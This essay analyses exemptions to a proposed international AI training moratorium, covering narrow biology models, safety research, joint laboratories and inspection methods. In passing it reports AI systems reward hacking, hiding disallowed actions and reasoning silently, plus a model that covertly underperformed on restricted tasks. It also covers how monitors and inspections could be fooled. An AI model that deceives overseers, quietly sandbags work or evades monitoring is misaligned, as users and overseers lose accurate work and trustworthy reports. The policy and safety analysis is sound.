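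Biologists could keep using Evo 2 and ESM3, which predate any agreement, so the exemption would be for their successors. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has recently grown 3.7-fold a year for the top protein language models and 2.2-fold a year for the top specialised models. At those rates, a protein language model that uses a tenth of the permitted maximum today would have a successor at the limit in less than two years, and a specialised model would have one in about three.

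The limits may also fall over time. If the technical body cut them threefold each year to offset better algorithms, the threshold for unapproved training would fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years, roughly the compute used to train RoseTTAFold. Better ways to train chatbots don't necessarily reduce the compute that protein models need, so ordinary academic biology could be monitored because of progress in a different field. Negotiators could freeze the limits for narrow models, but developers would then gain more from having a model classed as narrow.

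### The MIRI draft's two permissions

The MIRI draft deals with narrow AI in two places. Article VIII, on research, permits and encourages work on specific applications if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This exemption covers, for example, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

Article IV, on training, lets the technical body grant exemptions. An exemption can allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory could therefore be free to research DNA models but still need permission to train a large one.

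Scher and colleagues loosened the research rule when they revised it. The earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricted any improvement to frontier methods that made models more capable or AI development more efficient. It did not explicitly permit narrow applications.

The later text never defines "general cognitive capabilities". One paragraph of Article VIII allows research that does not advance those capabilities "toward ASI levels" (artificial superintelligence), but the next paragraph omits those words. A medical model that became slightly better at general reasoning might meet the first wording but not the second. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, researchers could ask the technical body where the boundary lies. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, though they would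 still need a criterion they could check.

### Where could the line go?

**Purpose.** A developer can state a model's purpose before training, and a court can understand it, but purposes change. AlphaFold 2's developers built it to predict protein structures, and researchers later adapted it to predict which small mutations disrupt a protein. *AI for Biologists* (2026) discusses AlphaFold alongside foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), partly because biologists often use it as one. Changes of this kind stay within biology and don't threaten a moratorium. Broad purposes are more of a problem, because a company could describe almost any general reasoning model as a tool for "scientific discovery", one of the applications that Article VIII permits.

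An exemption could depend on **training data**, because a model trained only on DNA is unlikely to write software. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since rescinded, used a data test to set a special reporting threshold, rather than an exemption, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Epoch AI pointed out that a large general model could train on every known protein sequence and still fall outside the special threshold, because biology would be a minority of its data.

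The word "primarily" would be even riskier in an exemption. A developer with permission to train a DNA model of Evo 2's size could fill 49% of the training data with ordinary text. Training on that text would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the MIRI draft allows for any general model. A safer rule would cap the computation spent on general text, for example at 10²² FLOP, the amount anyone may use without approval. In a run of Evo 2's size, that is about 0.4% of the data.

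What a model can produce is a better guide to whether it is narrow than its architecture, because many biological models are transformers, like most chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

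Under this test, a chess or weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with the same compute meets the criterion because it produces text, but the Commission would still not count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The criterion is only indicative, and a model that does not meet it can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks.

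The Commission can tolerate some misclassification, because for most models the classification leads to duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission even raised its threshold from the 10²² FLOP in its consultation draft, after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples were academic or non-profit research and not representative. In a moratorium, however, a misclassification could let a large general training run go ahead.

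Basing exemptions on measured capability comes closest to the purpose of a moratorium, but, as with a capability ban, test results are available only after training. The Commission also considers it infeasible to list precisely which capabilities make a model general. Capability tests are therefore better for checking an exemption than for granting one.

Another proposal regulates systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence (matching human experts) instead of defining narrow AI. A system strong in one of these properties could be trained without permission, one strong in two would have to be registered, and one strong in all three would need a safety plan approved before training and guarantees before release. AlphaFold is expert but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but not general, so neither would face the strictest rules. The proposal would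 also ban training any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

This would spare most scientific AI, but it is much looser than the MIRI draft because its compute cap is a thousand times higher. It would also let a developer train an expert, general model that only answers questions, as long as the developer registers it first. Turning such a model into an agent may take little more than software that lets it act on its own answers. According to the proposal, improving one of the three properties also tends to raise the others. The proposal therefore seems a less secure way to exempt narrow systems from a moratorium than a test of data and output.

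### Narrow models that are dangerous

Some biological models could help someone make a pathogen more harmful, even though they can't hold a conversation. The 2023 order therefore required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold for other models. xTrimoPGLM-100B, one of the models Epoch AI catalogued, was trained with six times the biological threshold.

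Many tools fell below even the lower threshold. RoseTTAFold used about 270 times less computation and cost around $10,000. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* concludes that limits on computation are impractical for many such tools. The Center for Health Security thinks that a very small number of biological models pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems and should undergo the same government evaluations.

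Developers have added few safeguards to biology models. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, count more than 360 of these models and find safeguards of any kind in fewer than 3%, although the most capable models tend to have more. One safeguard is to leave hazardous data out of training, but users can undo this once the weights are public. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that users of the first Evo model could add the missing kind of data back through fine-tuning.

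An exemption for narrow AI should therefore not be treated as proof that a model is safe. Under the MIRI draft, the director exempts activities "deemed safe" and could require a developer to keep a hazardous model's weights private. But a training limit low enough to cover RoseTTAFold would also cover much harmless research. Separate biosecurity rules, such as the tighter oversight of DNA synthesis that CSIS recommends, look like a better way to deal with small models.

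### General models with a narrow label

A company trying to evade a moratorium would be more likely to relabel a language model than a DNA model. An assistant for doctors has to follow instructions and reason about unfamiliar cases, so training a better one from scratch largely means training a better general model. A coding tool is an even worse candidate for an exemption, because models that write software can help to build their successors. The European Commission counts code as text, so calling a language model a coding tool would not exempt it under the output test.

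Fine-tuning a general model on medical records doesn't make it narrow, since it keeps most of its general capabilities. Under EU rules, a modified model counts as new only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training. The draft's ceiling is the safer rule because it applies regardless of how a model is labelled, and hospitals, like anyone else, can still adapt models within it. Raising the ceiling for "medical" post-training would allow more training of models that are still general.

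Some science models are also language models. Galactica-120B, which took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, learned mostly from text but also from protein databases. Another team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about proteins. The Center for Health Security points out that language models can now also operate separate biological models. A regulator could therefore exempt a new protein model but require scientists to connect it to an existing language model. They would probably get much of the benefit of a combined system without anyone training a new general one.

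### Does narrow training stay narrow?

The exemption would be unsafe if a large enough DNA or weather model became generally intelligent by itself. The best evidence on this comes from Evo 2, a DNA model. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Evo 2 could work out an abstract rule from examples in its input. Researchers had often attributed this ability to the special properties of human language.

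One study tested the DNA model Evo 2 and the Qwen3 language models on 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for instance by reversing it. Evo 2 got the examples in DNA letters, and the Qwen3 models got them in ordinary digits. Both families improved steadily as the number of examples grew. Evo 2 did best at copying and local changes, and the language models did better when the answer depended on a summary of the whole string.

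So narrow training can produce some general ability, and a rule that assumed otherwise would be wrong. But Evo 2's general ability was modest. With a single example, it did worse than a program that always guessed the most common answer, and puzzles with eight binary digits are far simpler than planning or writing software. The result justifies testing large scientific models but not banning them.

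The effects of narrow training spread more readily when the model is already general. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models on worked mathematics problems. Some examples shared a topic with the target problems, such as probability, and others came from a different topic but used the same solution method. The examples with the same method helped more in all 40 comparisons. An inspector who checked only the topic of the training data would have misjudged where the models would improve.

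A model can also pick up skills that its training questions don't cover. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a small "student" model answered questions while a stronger "teacher" model corrected it. Students that practised only on programming or science questions generally got better at mathematics too. For this kind of training, an inspector would need to know which teacher the developer used as well as what the questions were about.

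*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that had improved at mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than those fine-tuned on worked examples. A developer who asked to use reinforcement learning on a "mathematics-only" language model would therefore deserve more suspicion than one who asked to fine-tune it on solved problems.

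### Methods that carry over

Techniques developed for a narrow model may be useful in general models, even if the narrow model itself stays narrow. Biology models adopted the transformer from language models, and techniques can also move in the other direction. Evo 2's design lets it process about a million DNA letters at once, and a similar design might help a language model work through very long documents.

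Methods that save computation are a greater concern. *Data-Centric AI Governance* describes Pixelfly, a technique that cut the number of weights in image-recognition models by an average of 68% without reducing their accuracy. If the full saving carried over to a language model, the rule of thumb implies that training would take about a third of the compute. That is roughly a year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

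The MIRI draft only partly addresses the risk that training methods developed for narrow AI could also improve general-purpose systems. It restricts improvements to methods for training general-purpose systems, but a chemist who invents a better way to train molecular models may not know whether it would work on text. The approved-methods list would stop a developer from using the chemist's method in a large language model without approval. But the chemist would need the same approval to use it in a large molecular model, and once the method was on the list, anyone could ask to use it.

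The technical body could approve a method for use in only one field. That would protect the monitored tier, but people could still try a published method in runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anybody. Reviewing methods before publication would prevent this, but it would cause delays and secrecy in fields that have little to do with superintelligence. It would make sense to limit review to methods that save a lot of compute and are not tied to one kind of data.

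### What could an inspector test?

For runs above 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft gives inspectors supervised access to all the training data and code, but they wouldn't have to read everything. In the earlier example, a rule allowed general text to make up about 0.4% of a DNA model's training data. If a developer reached that limit, a random sample of 1,000 pieces of equal length would include some general text with about 99% probability (1 − 0.9956¹⁰⁰⁰), and the number of such pieces would roughly indicate the total.

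A developer could disguise any document by writing it in DNA letters, the way Breslow and colleagues wrote their puzzles. Inspectors could compare a sample of the training data with public sequence databases and ask where any unmatched sequences came from, although a company with private data could cheat more easily. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the developer trained on the data it showed them, for instance by rerunning parts of the training.

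The next check is of the model's inputs and outputs. A model that outputs only temperatures and wind speeds can't write code, and an inspector can confirm this from the program before the run starts. The developer could later replace the output stage and retrain the model on text, but the MIRI draft would count that as post-training and cap it at 10²³ FLOP. Under that cap, a model of Evo 2's size could be trained on about 400 billion tokens. That is far fewer than the 9.3 trillion nucleotides Evo 2 was trained on, but still enough text to justify a ban on converting exempted models.

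Inspectors could then test the finished model, and versions saved during training, on tasks outside its field. The results for Evo 2 suggest that they should give the model many examples, because Evo 2 would have looked incapable if given only one. They could also briefly fine-tune a copy of the model, and an untrained model of the same design, on language or programming. If the exempted model learned much faster, its narrow training would have given it more general abilities. Nobody has established how large a difference should worry an inspector, so at first the test would be more useful for deciding when to pause a run than for proving a violation.

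These checks work much better for some applicants than for others. Regulators could reasonably presume approval for a DNA or weather model that neither reads nor writes language, up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and offer a supervised route above that. A medical or coding model that learns mainly from text should stay under the ordinary limits, because inspectors cannot yet separate its professional skill from its general ability.

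## Which safety research could continue?

A regulator can recognise a DNA model by its data and outputs, but safety researchers work on the same general-purpose language models that a moratorium targets. They also have an unusual claim to an exemption, because it is hard to see how a moratorium could end if it stopped their work. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the MIRI draft's restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

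### What the research needs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates assessing the risks of AI systems from building trustworthy ones. For a moratorium, sorting projects by how much training they involve is more useful.

Evaluation (testing how a model behaves) and interpretability (studying the computations inside it) mostly use finished models. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Goodfire then built probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect reward hacking in real time. Training a probe takes very little computation and leaves the model unchanged.

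Some interpretability methods need much more training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works) in ordinary English, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. The MIRI draft would count this as post-training. For a model with 100 billion weights, updating both copies takes about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so the 10²² FLOP that anyone may use without approval would cover about 8 billion tokens, or less than a billion for a model ten times larger.

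Researchers also train flawed models on purpose, to learn how a flaw develops and whether their tests can find it. These experiments can be small. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 80 minutes on one H100 at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. The same experiment on a model with 100 billion weights would still use less than 1% of the compute allowed without approval.

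The draft would hinder safety research that requires large post-training runs. A method that keeps a small model honest may fail after millions of reinforcement learning attempts. Researchers can find out only by doing a run of that size, usually alongside a second run without the method for comparison. Such runs could need the inspectors' approval or exceed the post-training ceiling.

The approved-methods list could be a bigger obstacle than the ceiling, because researchers want these runs so they can test new methods, which would not yet be on the list. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence that someone had done restricted research. The draft's exemption clause names "safety evaluations", but training a model with a new alignment method isn't obviously an evaluation, and the clause does not expressly lift the post-training ceiling. Negotiators should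 probably name alignment training in the exemption.

Research by AI systems themselves is mostly inference, so FLOP limits on training would hardly affect it. The draft's research restrictions matter more there.

Other proposals would affect this work quite differently. The 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling in the Sanders bill's pause would allow nearly all of it. But if the bill also bans systems with the capacity to deceive people, as Roll Call's account suggests, a researcher who trained even a small deceptive model to study deception might break the law. Miotti's treaty would stop most research on frontier models, even research that involves no training, because nobody could legally possess a model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

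### Does safety research need newer models?

Amodei argued against the 2023 pause on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak to show the problems researchers wanted to study. A halt today could have the same drawback if the next serious problems appear only in the next models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, today's models do not yet show the failures that worry him most.

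Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, but they think humanity could not recover from a failure at that point, and they see this as a reason not to build such models to study them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether researchers could safely study a slightly stronger model, and partly about how much they can still learn from existing models.

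*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives evidence for both sides. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but it now gives more attention to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read what the models do write may miss what matters. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

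Researchers could not have measured these changes by studying only the older models, which supports the case for access to new ones. But existing models still show enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. To explain such incidents, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic runs monitors based on its interpretability tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

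A pause would also stop the models from changing while researchers test their tools. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. Without a pause, a team that spends a year validating a monitor on one generation of models may have to start again on the next.

Many older questions also remain open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by more than two dozen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, describes the unsolved problems in one branch of interpretability. The field may even have misunderstood some of its first results. Early researchers found a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded from examples like this that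 networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, which would make them very hard to interpret.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, re-examined InceptionV1, the image model studied most in early interpretability research. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems and weak tools for the neurons that were hard to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis. Whether or not it holds up, experts still disagree about a small and much-studied network.

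Google DeepMind's team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) prefer to work directly on safety problems and measure their progress empirically. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how researchers can test methods on stand-in tasks using today's models. These are arguments about research strategy, and they don't prove that work on current models would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

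On this evidence, safety researchers would still have useful work during a moratorium of a few years. A longer moratorium would be more of a concern, because researchers would eventually want to know whether their methods still work on a somewhat stronger model. That is one argument for a shared international laboratory. Access is a more immediate problem, because outside researchers can put questions to a company's model but cannot study its activations unless the company cooperates. Legal permission to do safety research might therefore be of little use without a right to examine the strongest existing models.

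### Why "safety" cannot be a label researchers give themselves

Learning from human feedback shows how hard it is to separate safety work from capability work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI agents by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour they preferred. The work was partly about alignment, since people often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do. OpenAI later used the technique to make language models follow instructions, which made the models far more useful and more profitable to build, and helped lead to ChatGPT.

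The two aims still overlap. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that develops methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Building a dataset that improves all three is both safety research and product development. Goodfire's probes could also serve both aims, because a developer who can detect reward hacking can train agents that finish their tasks properly. Capabilities research can also help safety research. The design changes that made Cammarata's image models easier to interpret came from people trying to help deep networks learn better.

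If a safety label were enough for an exemption, a company could honestly apply it to much of its ordinary post-training and continue that work. A regulator would do better to ask what else the results could be used for, especially whether they would help someone train a stronger general model or train one with less computation.

Anthropic has already tried a restriction by technical subject. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less useful for developing frontier language models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, the limits covered pre-training pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. So, by the company's own estimate, such a restriction can be narrow.

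But Anthropic did not tell users when the limits applied. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised two days after the release. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, described the company as walking the policy back. Secrecy is particularly bad for research. If an experiment fails because the model quietly did worse work, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the idea was bad. A moratorium that restricted research through AI models should at least require the models to refuse openly, so that safety researchers could appeal.

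### Controlled and prohibited research

The MIRI draft restricts research according to its likely effect. Article VIII restricts better training methods for general-purpose AI if they would significantly increase capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed. Most interpretability and evaluation research would remain unrestricted. Training with human feedback might well have been restricted if the draft had existed in 2017 and anyone had foreseen how the method would improve language models.

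A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. A member state could allow **controlled** research if it monitored the work and let the division review it. **Prohibited** research would be illegal, and members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The draft doesn't specify which research belongs in which class. Alignment methods that change how developers train general models would be natural candidates for the controlled class, because a complete ban would block the research needed to end the moratorium.

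The division could move the boundary at a researcher's request, and the director could also move it using the 30-day emergency power. That makes sense for a dangerous discovery, but it could make a project illegal halfway through.

Research on verification also needs controlled status. The draft restricts work that would undermine inspections, including methods for training outside monitored facilities. But trying to fool a detector is the only good way to find out whether it works, as Rahman and Tajdari did when they disguised training as other work. If such tests were illegal, inspectors would discover weaknesses in their equipment only after someone had exploited them.

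### Could AI systems do the safety research?

Some researchers hope that AI systems will do most alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause might be enough. OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team had this aim, and Scher and colleagues describe it as a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

Scher and colleagues concede that having AI systems do alignment research might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but they call relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early human-level systems may not be able to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence quickly, and that more capable systems would have a better chance but are dangerous to build. They also argue that the AI systems doing the research may not be trustworthy. Either the systems must already be aligned, or people must get useful work out of misaligned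 ones, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely on their face. They add that companies have published no detailed plan.

Supporters reply that people don't have to trust an AI researcher if they can check its work. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team and later joined Anthropic, has argued that judging a piece of research is generally easier than producing it. Model auditing provides some evidence for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their tool for describing activations and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

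That test had a known answer, though, because researchers had planted the flaw themselves. Nobody has such an answer for aligning a superintelligence, and a plausible but wrong theory could survive for years. Checking also gets harder if the AI doing the research does more of its reasoning silently, the trend Lindsey describes. Scher and colleagues have the stronger argument against counting on automated research, but not necessarily against using it. Their first objection is much weaker under a moratorium, because existing models could search for bugs, run experiments and audit other models without anybody building a stronger one. People would still have to check the results, and the same models could just as easily look for better training methods, so inspectors would need records of what the models did.

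### How could inspectors check the boundary?

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research but does not specify which research to ban. Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, twelve apply to declared high-risk organisations, and five apply to declared chips. The other three would limit the development or spread of dangerous models and methods. A safety laboratory that worked on frontier models would mostly encounter the twelve for high-risk organisations.

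A laboratory might have to register its research plans before starting. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidents and remove excuses, since if prohibited work turned up later, either the reviewers had misjudged the plan or the laboratory had bypassed them, which would be a flagrant violation. Ethics boards already review plans for research on people, but slowly, and Scher thinks automation could make review much faster. Review would not solve the problem that human feedback illustrates, because, as Scher acknowledges, the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

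Auditors could also work full-time inside the laboratory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who saw the daily work would be more likely than a remote reviewer to notice when an honesty experiment had turned into general product training, but would also see the company's secrets.

Review before publication would stop a laboratory from spreading a training method that turned out to be dangerous. But it would also hinder safety research, which depends on outsiders testing the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished tools for popular open models, and a cautious reviewer might have held those back for months.

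Scher gives all three measures a lower priority than automated code review, in which an AI system reads a laboratory's code and experiment logs and reports only possible violations. This would expose fewer secrets to human inspectors. But the reviewing system would have to resist manipulation and not sabotage the inspection, so the method depends on solving some of the same alignment problems that the laboratory is working on.

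None of this works well for small projects, such as those that produced about half of the advances behind DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on fewer than eight H100s. In total computation, that limit is about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about 35 hours at the MIRI draft's assumed speed. The draft lets anyone use ten times as much without approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

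Someone cheating with small experiments doesn't need to pass them off as safety research, so close supervision of small safety experiments would mostly burden honest researchers. Scher warns that badly designed checks could suppress legitimate research. The larger the experiment, the more a cheat gains by calling it safety research, because large tests use chips that inspectors can see. Regulators could reasonably leave small experiments alone, require registration for those above 10²² FLOP, and put auditors in laboratories that do the largest post-training runs.

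Staff may be the best check on a falsely labelled project, since they know its real purpose. Scher considers whistleblowers one of the most effective ways to find secret projects, and suggests paying them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its programme offers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

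## Should a joint international laboratory be exempt?

In a long moratorium, safety researchers would eventually want to test their methods on a somewhat stronger model. Several proposals would let one shared institution train such a model while everyone else stayed below the limit. This exemption would be much bigger than one for a DNA model or a safety experiment, because it would cover the work the moratorium exists to stop.

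### The 2023 design

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium called MAGIC in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The United States and China could lead the first group of members, and every other country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the moratorium but only a small group to do the most advanced work, so membership would not give a country access to the research. MAGIC would choose its scientists for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to include many nationalities.

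The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and its sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. Even researchers from member countries would see results only after vetting. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries from narrow AI.

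MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models. If it could not prove that a model was safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and name no outside body that could stop one of MAGIC's own training runs. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), would also have MAGIC set the limit for everyone else, certify national regulators and maintain a "kill switch" for AI emergencies. MAGIC would therefore set and help enforce a rule from which it is exempt. World leaders would share the decision to build more powerful systems, but Miotti doesn't explain what would happen if they disagreed with each other or with MAGIC's researchers.

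The compute-cap treaty that Miotti drafted in the same year does not contain this exemption. It commits members only to negotiate over an agency that could lift the limit. That agency would also research highly powerful AI, but every member would have to prohibit the models it would presumably need to study. Negotiators would have to add an exemption or accept that the agency could work only on smaller models.

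### Ceilings, refusals and a later start

Other proposals would limit the laboratory too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would let a joint laboratory train models between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would ban anything larger. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, for the Canadian think tank CIGI, use levels of risk instead of FLOP. Their laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level of risk and stop at an "unacceptable" one.

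Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption for an international research institute. Their footnote lists the proposals they disagree with but gives no reasons. Their treaty may not need one, because it allows large training runs that pass audits by national safety institutes. A joint laboratory could train on the same terms as a company, so an exemption would only free it from the audits. Scholefield and colleagues also consider trade and benefit-sharing more promising than joint research as incentives to sign.

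Scher and colleagues would put a joint project near the end of a moratorium, listing a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the MIRI draft's restrictions. They reject a joint project as an alternative to a halt because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, and they expect an international body to have the same problem as a company.

| Proposal | Limit for everyone else | Limit on the joint laboratory |
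| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed ceiling |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation (Bilge) | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| CIGI proposal (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | "Tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk |
| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) | 10²⁴ FLOP | The same, unless the agency lifts it |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Depends on audits | Depends on the same audits |
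| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ FLOP | No exemption for a joint laboratory during the halt |

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed recent design is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that describes the paper as work in progress. The design is based on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded together to build and own a global satellite communications system.

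The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Outsiders would need the project's approval to train above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. They would also have to show that their models could not meaningfully automate AI research.

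The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the training limit, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be allocated by shares, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the vote and the support of six of the nine founders.

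The second condition matters more than it may seem. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the other shares counted, the American share of the vote would be:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds, so only the founders' separate approval would limit American control. The draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal requires only two-thirds of the vote, without the founders' separate approval.

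Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be used only with the consent of six founders. Forethought proposes these physical safeguards to stop the United States from seizing the project, but would split the weights only if this is technically feasible. The protection would probably be weakest while a model was running, because the chips need usable weights and half of the project's computing capacity would be on American territory.

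This is closer to a monopoly on frontier training than to an exemption from a moratorium. The project would fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result, but thinks the added control, including the ability to stop and start, would be worth it.

### Would a shared laboratory end the race?

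The main argument for a joint laboratory is that countries have less reason to race if they all own the leading project. A laboratory without competitors could also pause for a few months without falling behind. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should together back the world's best AI laboratory because the race for AI supremacy is misguided.

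Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" because frontier AI is militarily important and the risk of espionage and model theft is high. He prefers an American-led partnership with allies and companies, which would be easier to secure but would exclude China, the main rival. Forethought's plan has the same weakness because it invites China only as a junior member. Forethought concedes that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict.

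*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" to give its members more weight in AI governance. Such a partnership would add a competitor to the race unless other countries also stopped training.

A moratorium with good inspections would already remove much of the motive to race, since each side could see that the others had stopped. A joint laboratory might still make the agreement last longer, because members could expect some benefit from future AI. It could also make members suspect that one of them was learning more than the others and preparing to leave.

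Another argument is that the laboratory would give frontier researchers useful work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their draft restricts. A laboratory could employ a good share of them where inspectors could see their work. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a suggestion that a joint project could attract technical talent to the bodies overseeing an agreement. But inspections and safety research on existing models need many of the same skills, so governments could hire these people without exempting anyone from the training limit, though some researchers would no doubt find that work less exciting.

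### Who would control it?

Scher and colleagues think that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. A laboratory under several governments should spread control more widely. Belfield compares allied, national and private projects, and ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety and protection against misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility.

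Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Forethought takes this as a reason to have a coalition of democracies run the project under temporary rules, and to give other countries benefits and assurances about their sovereignty.

However, Belfield and Forethought both compare a joint project with other ways of building AGI. Their arguments are useful if somebody is going to build it anyway. They are much less useful for deciding whether governments that had stopped all frontier training should make an exception, because a moratorium without a laboratory would avoid this concentration of power for as long as it held.

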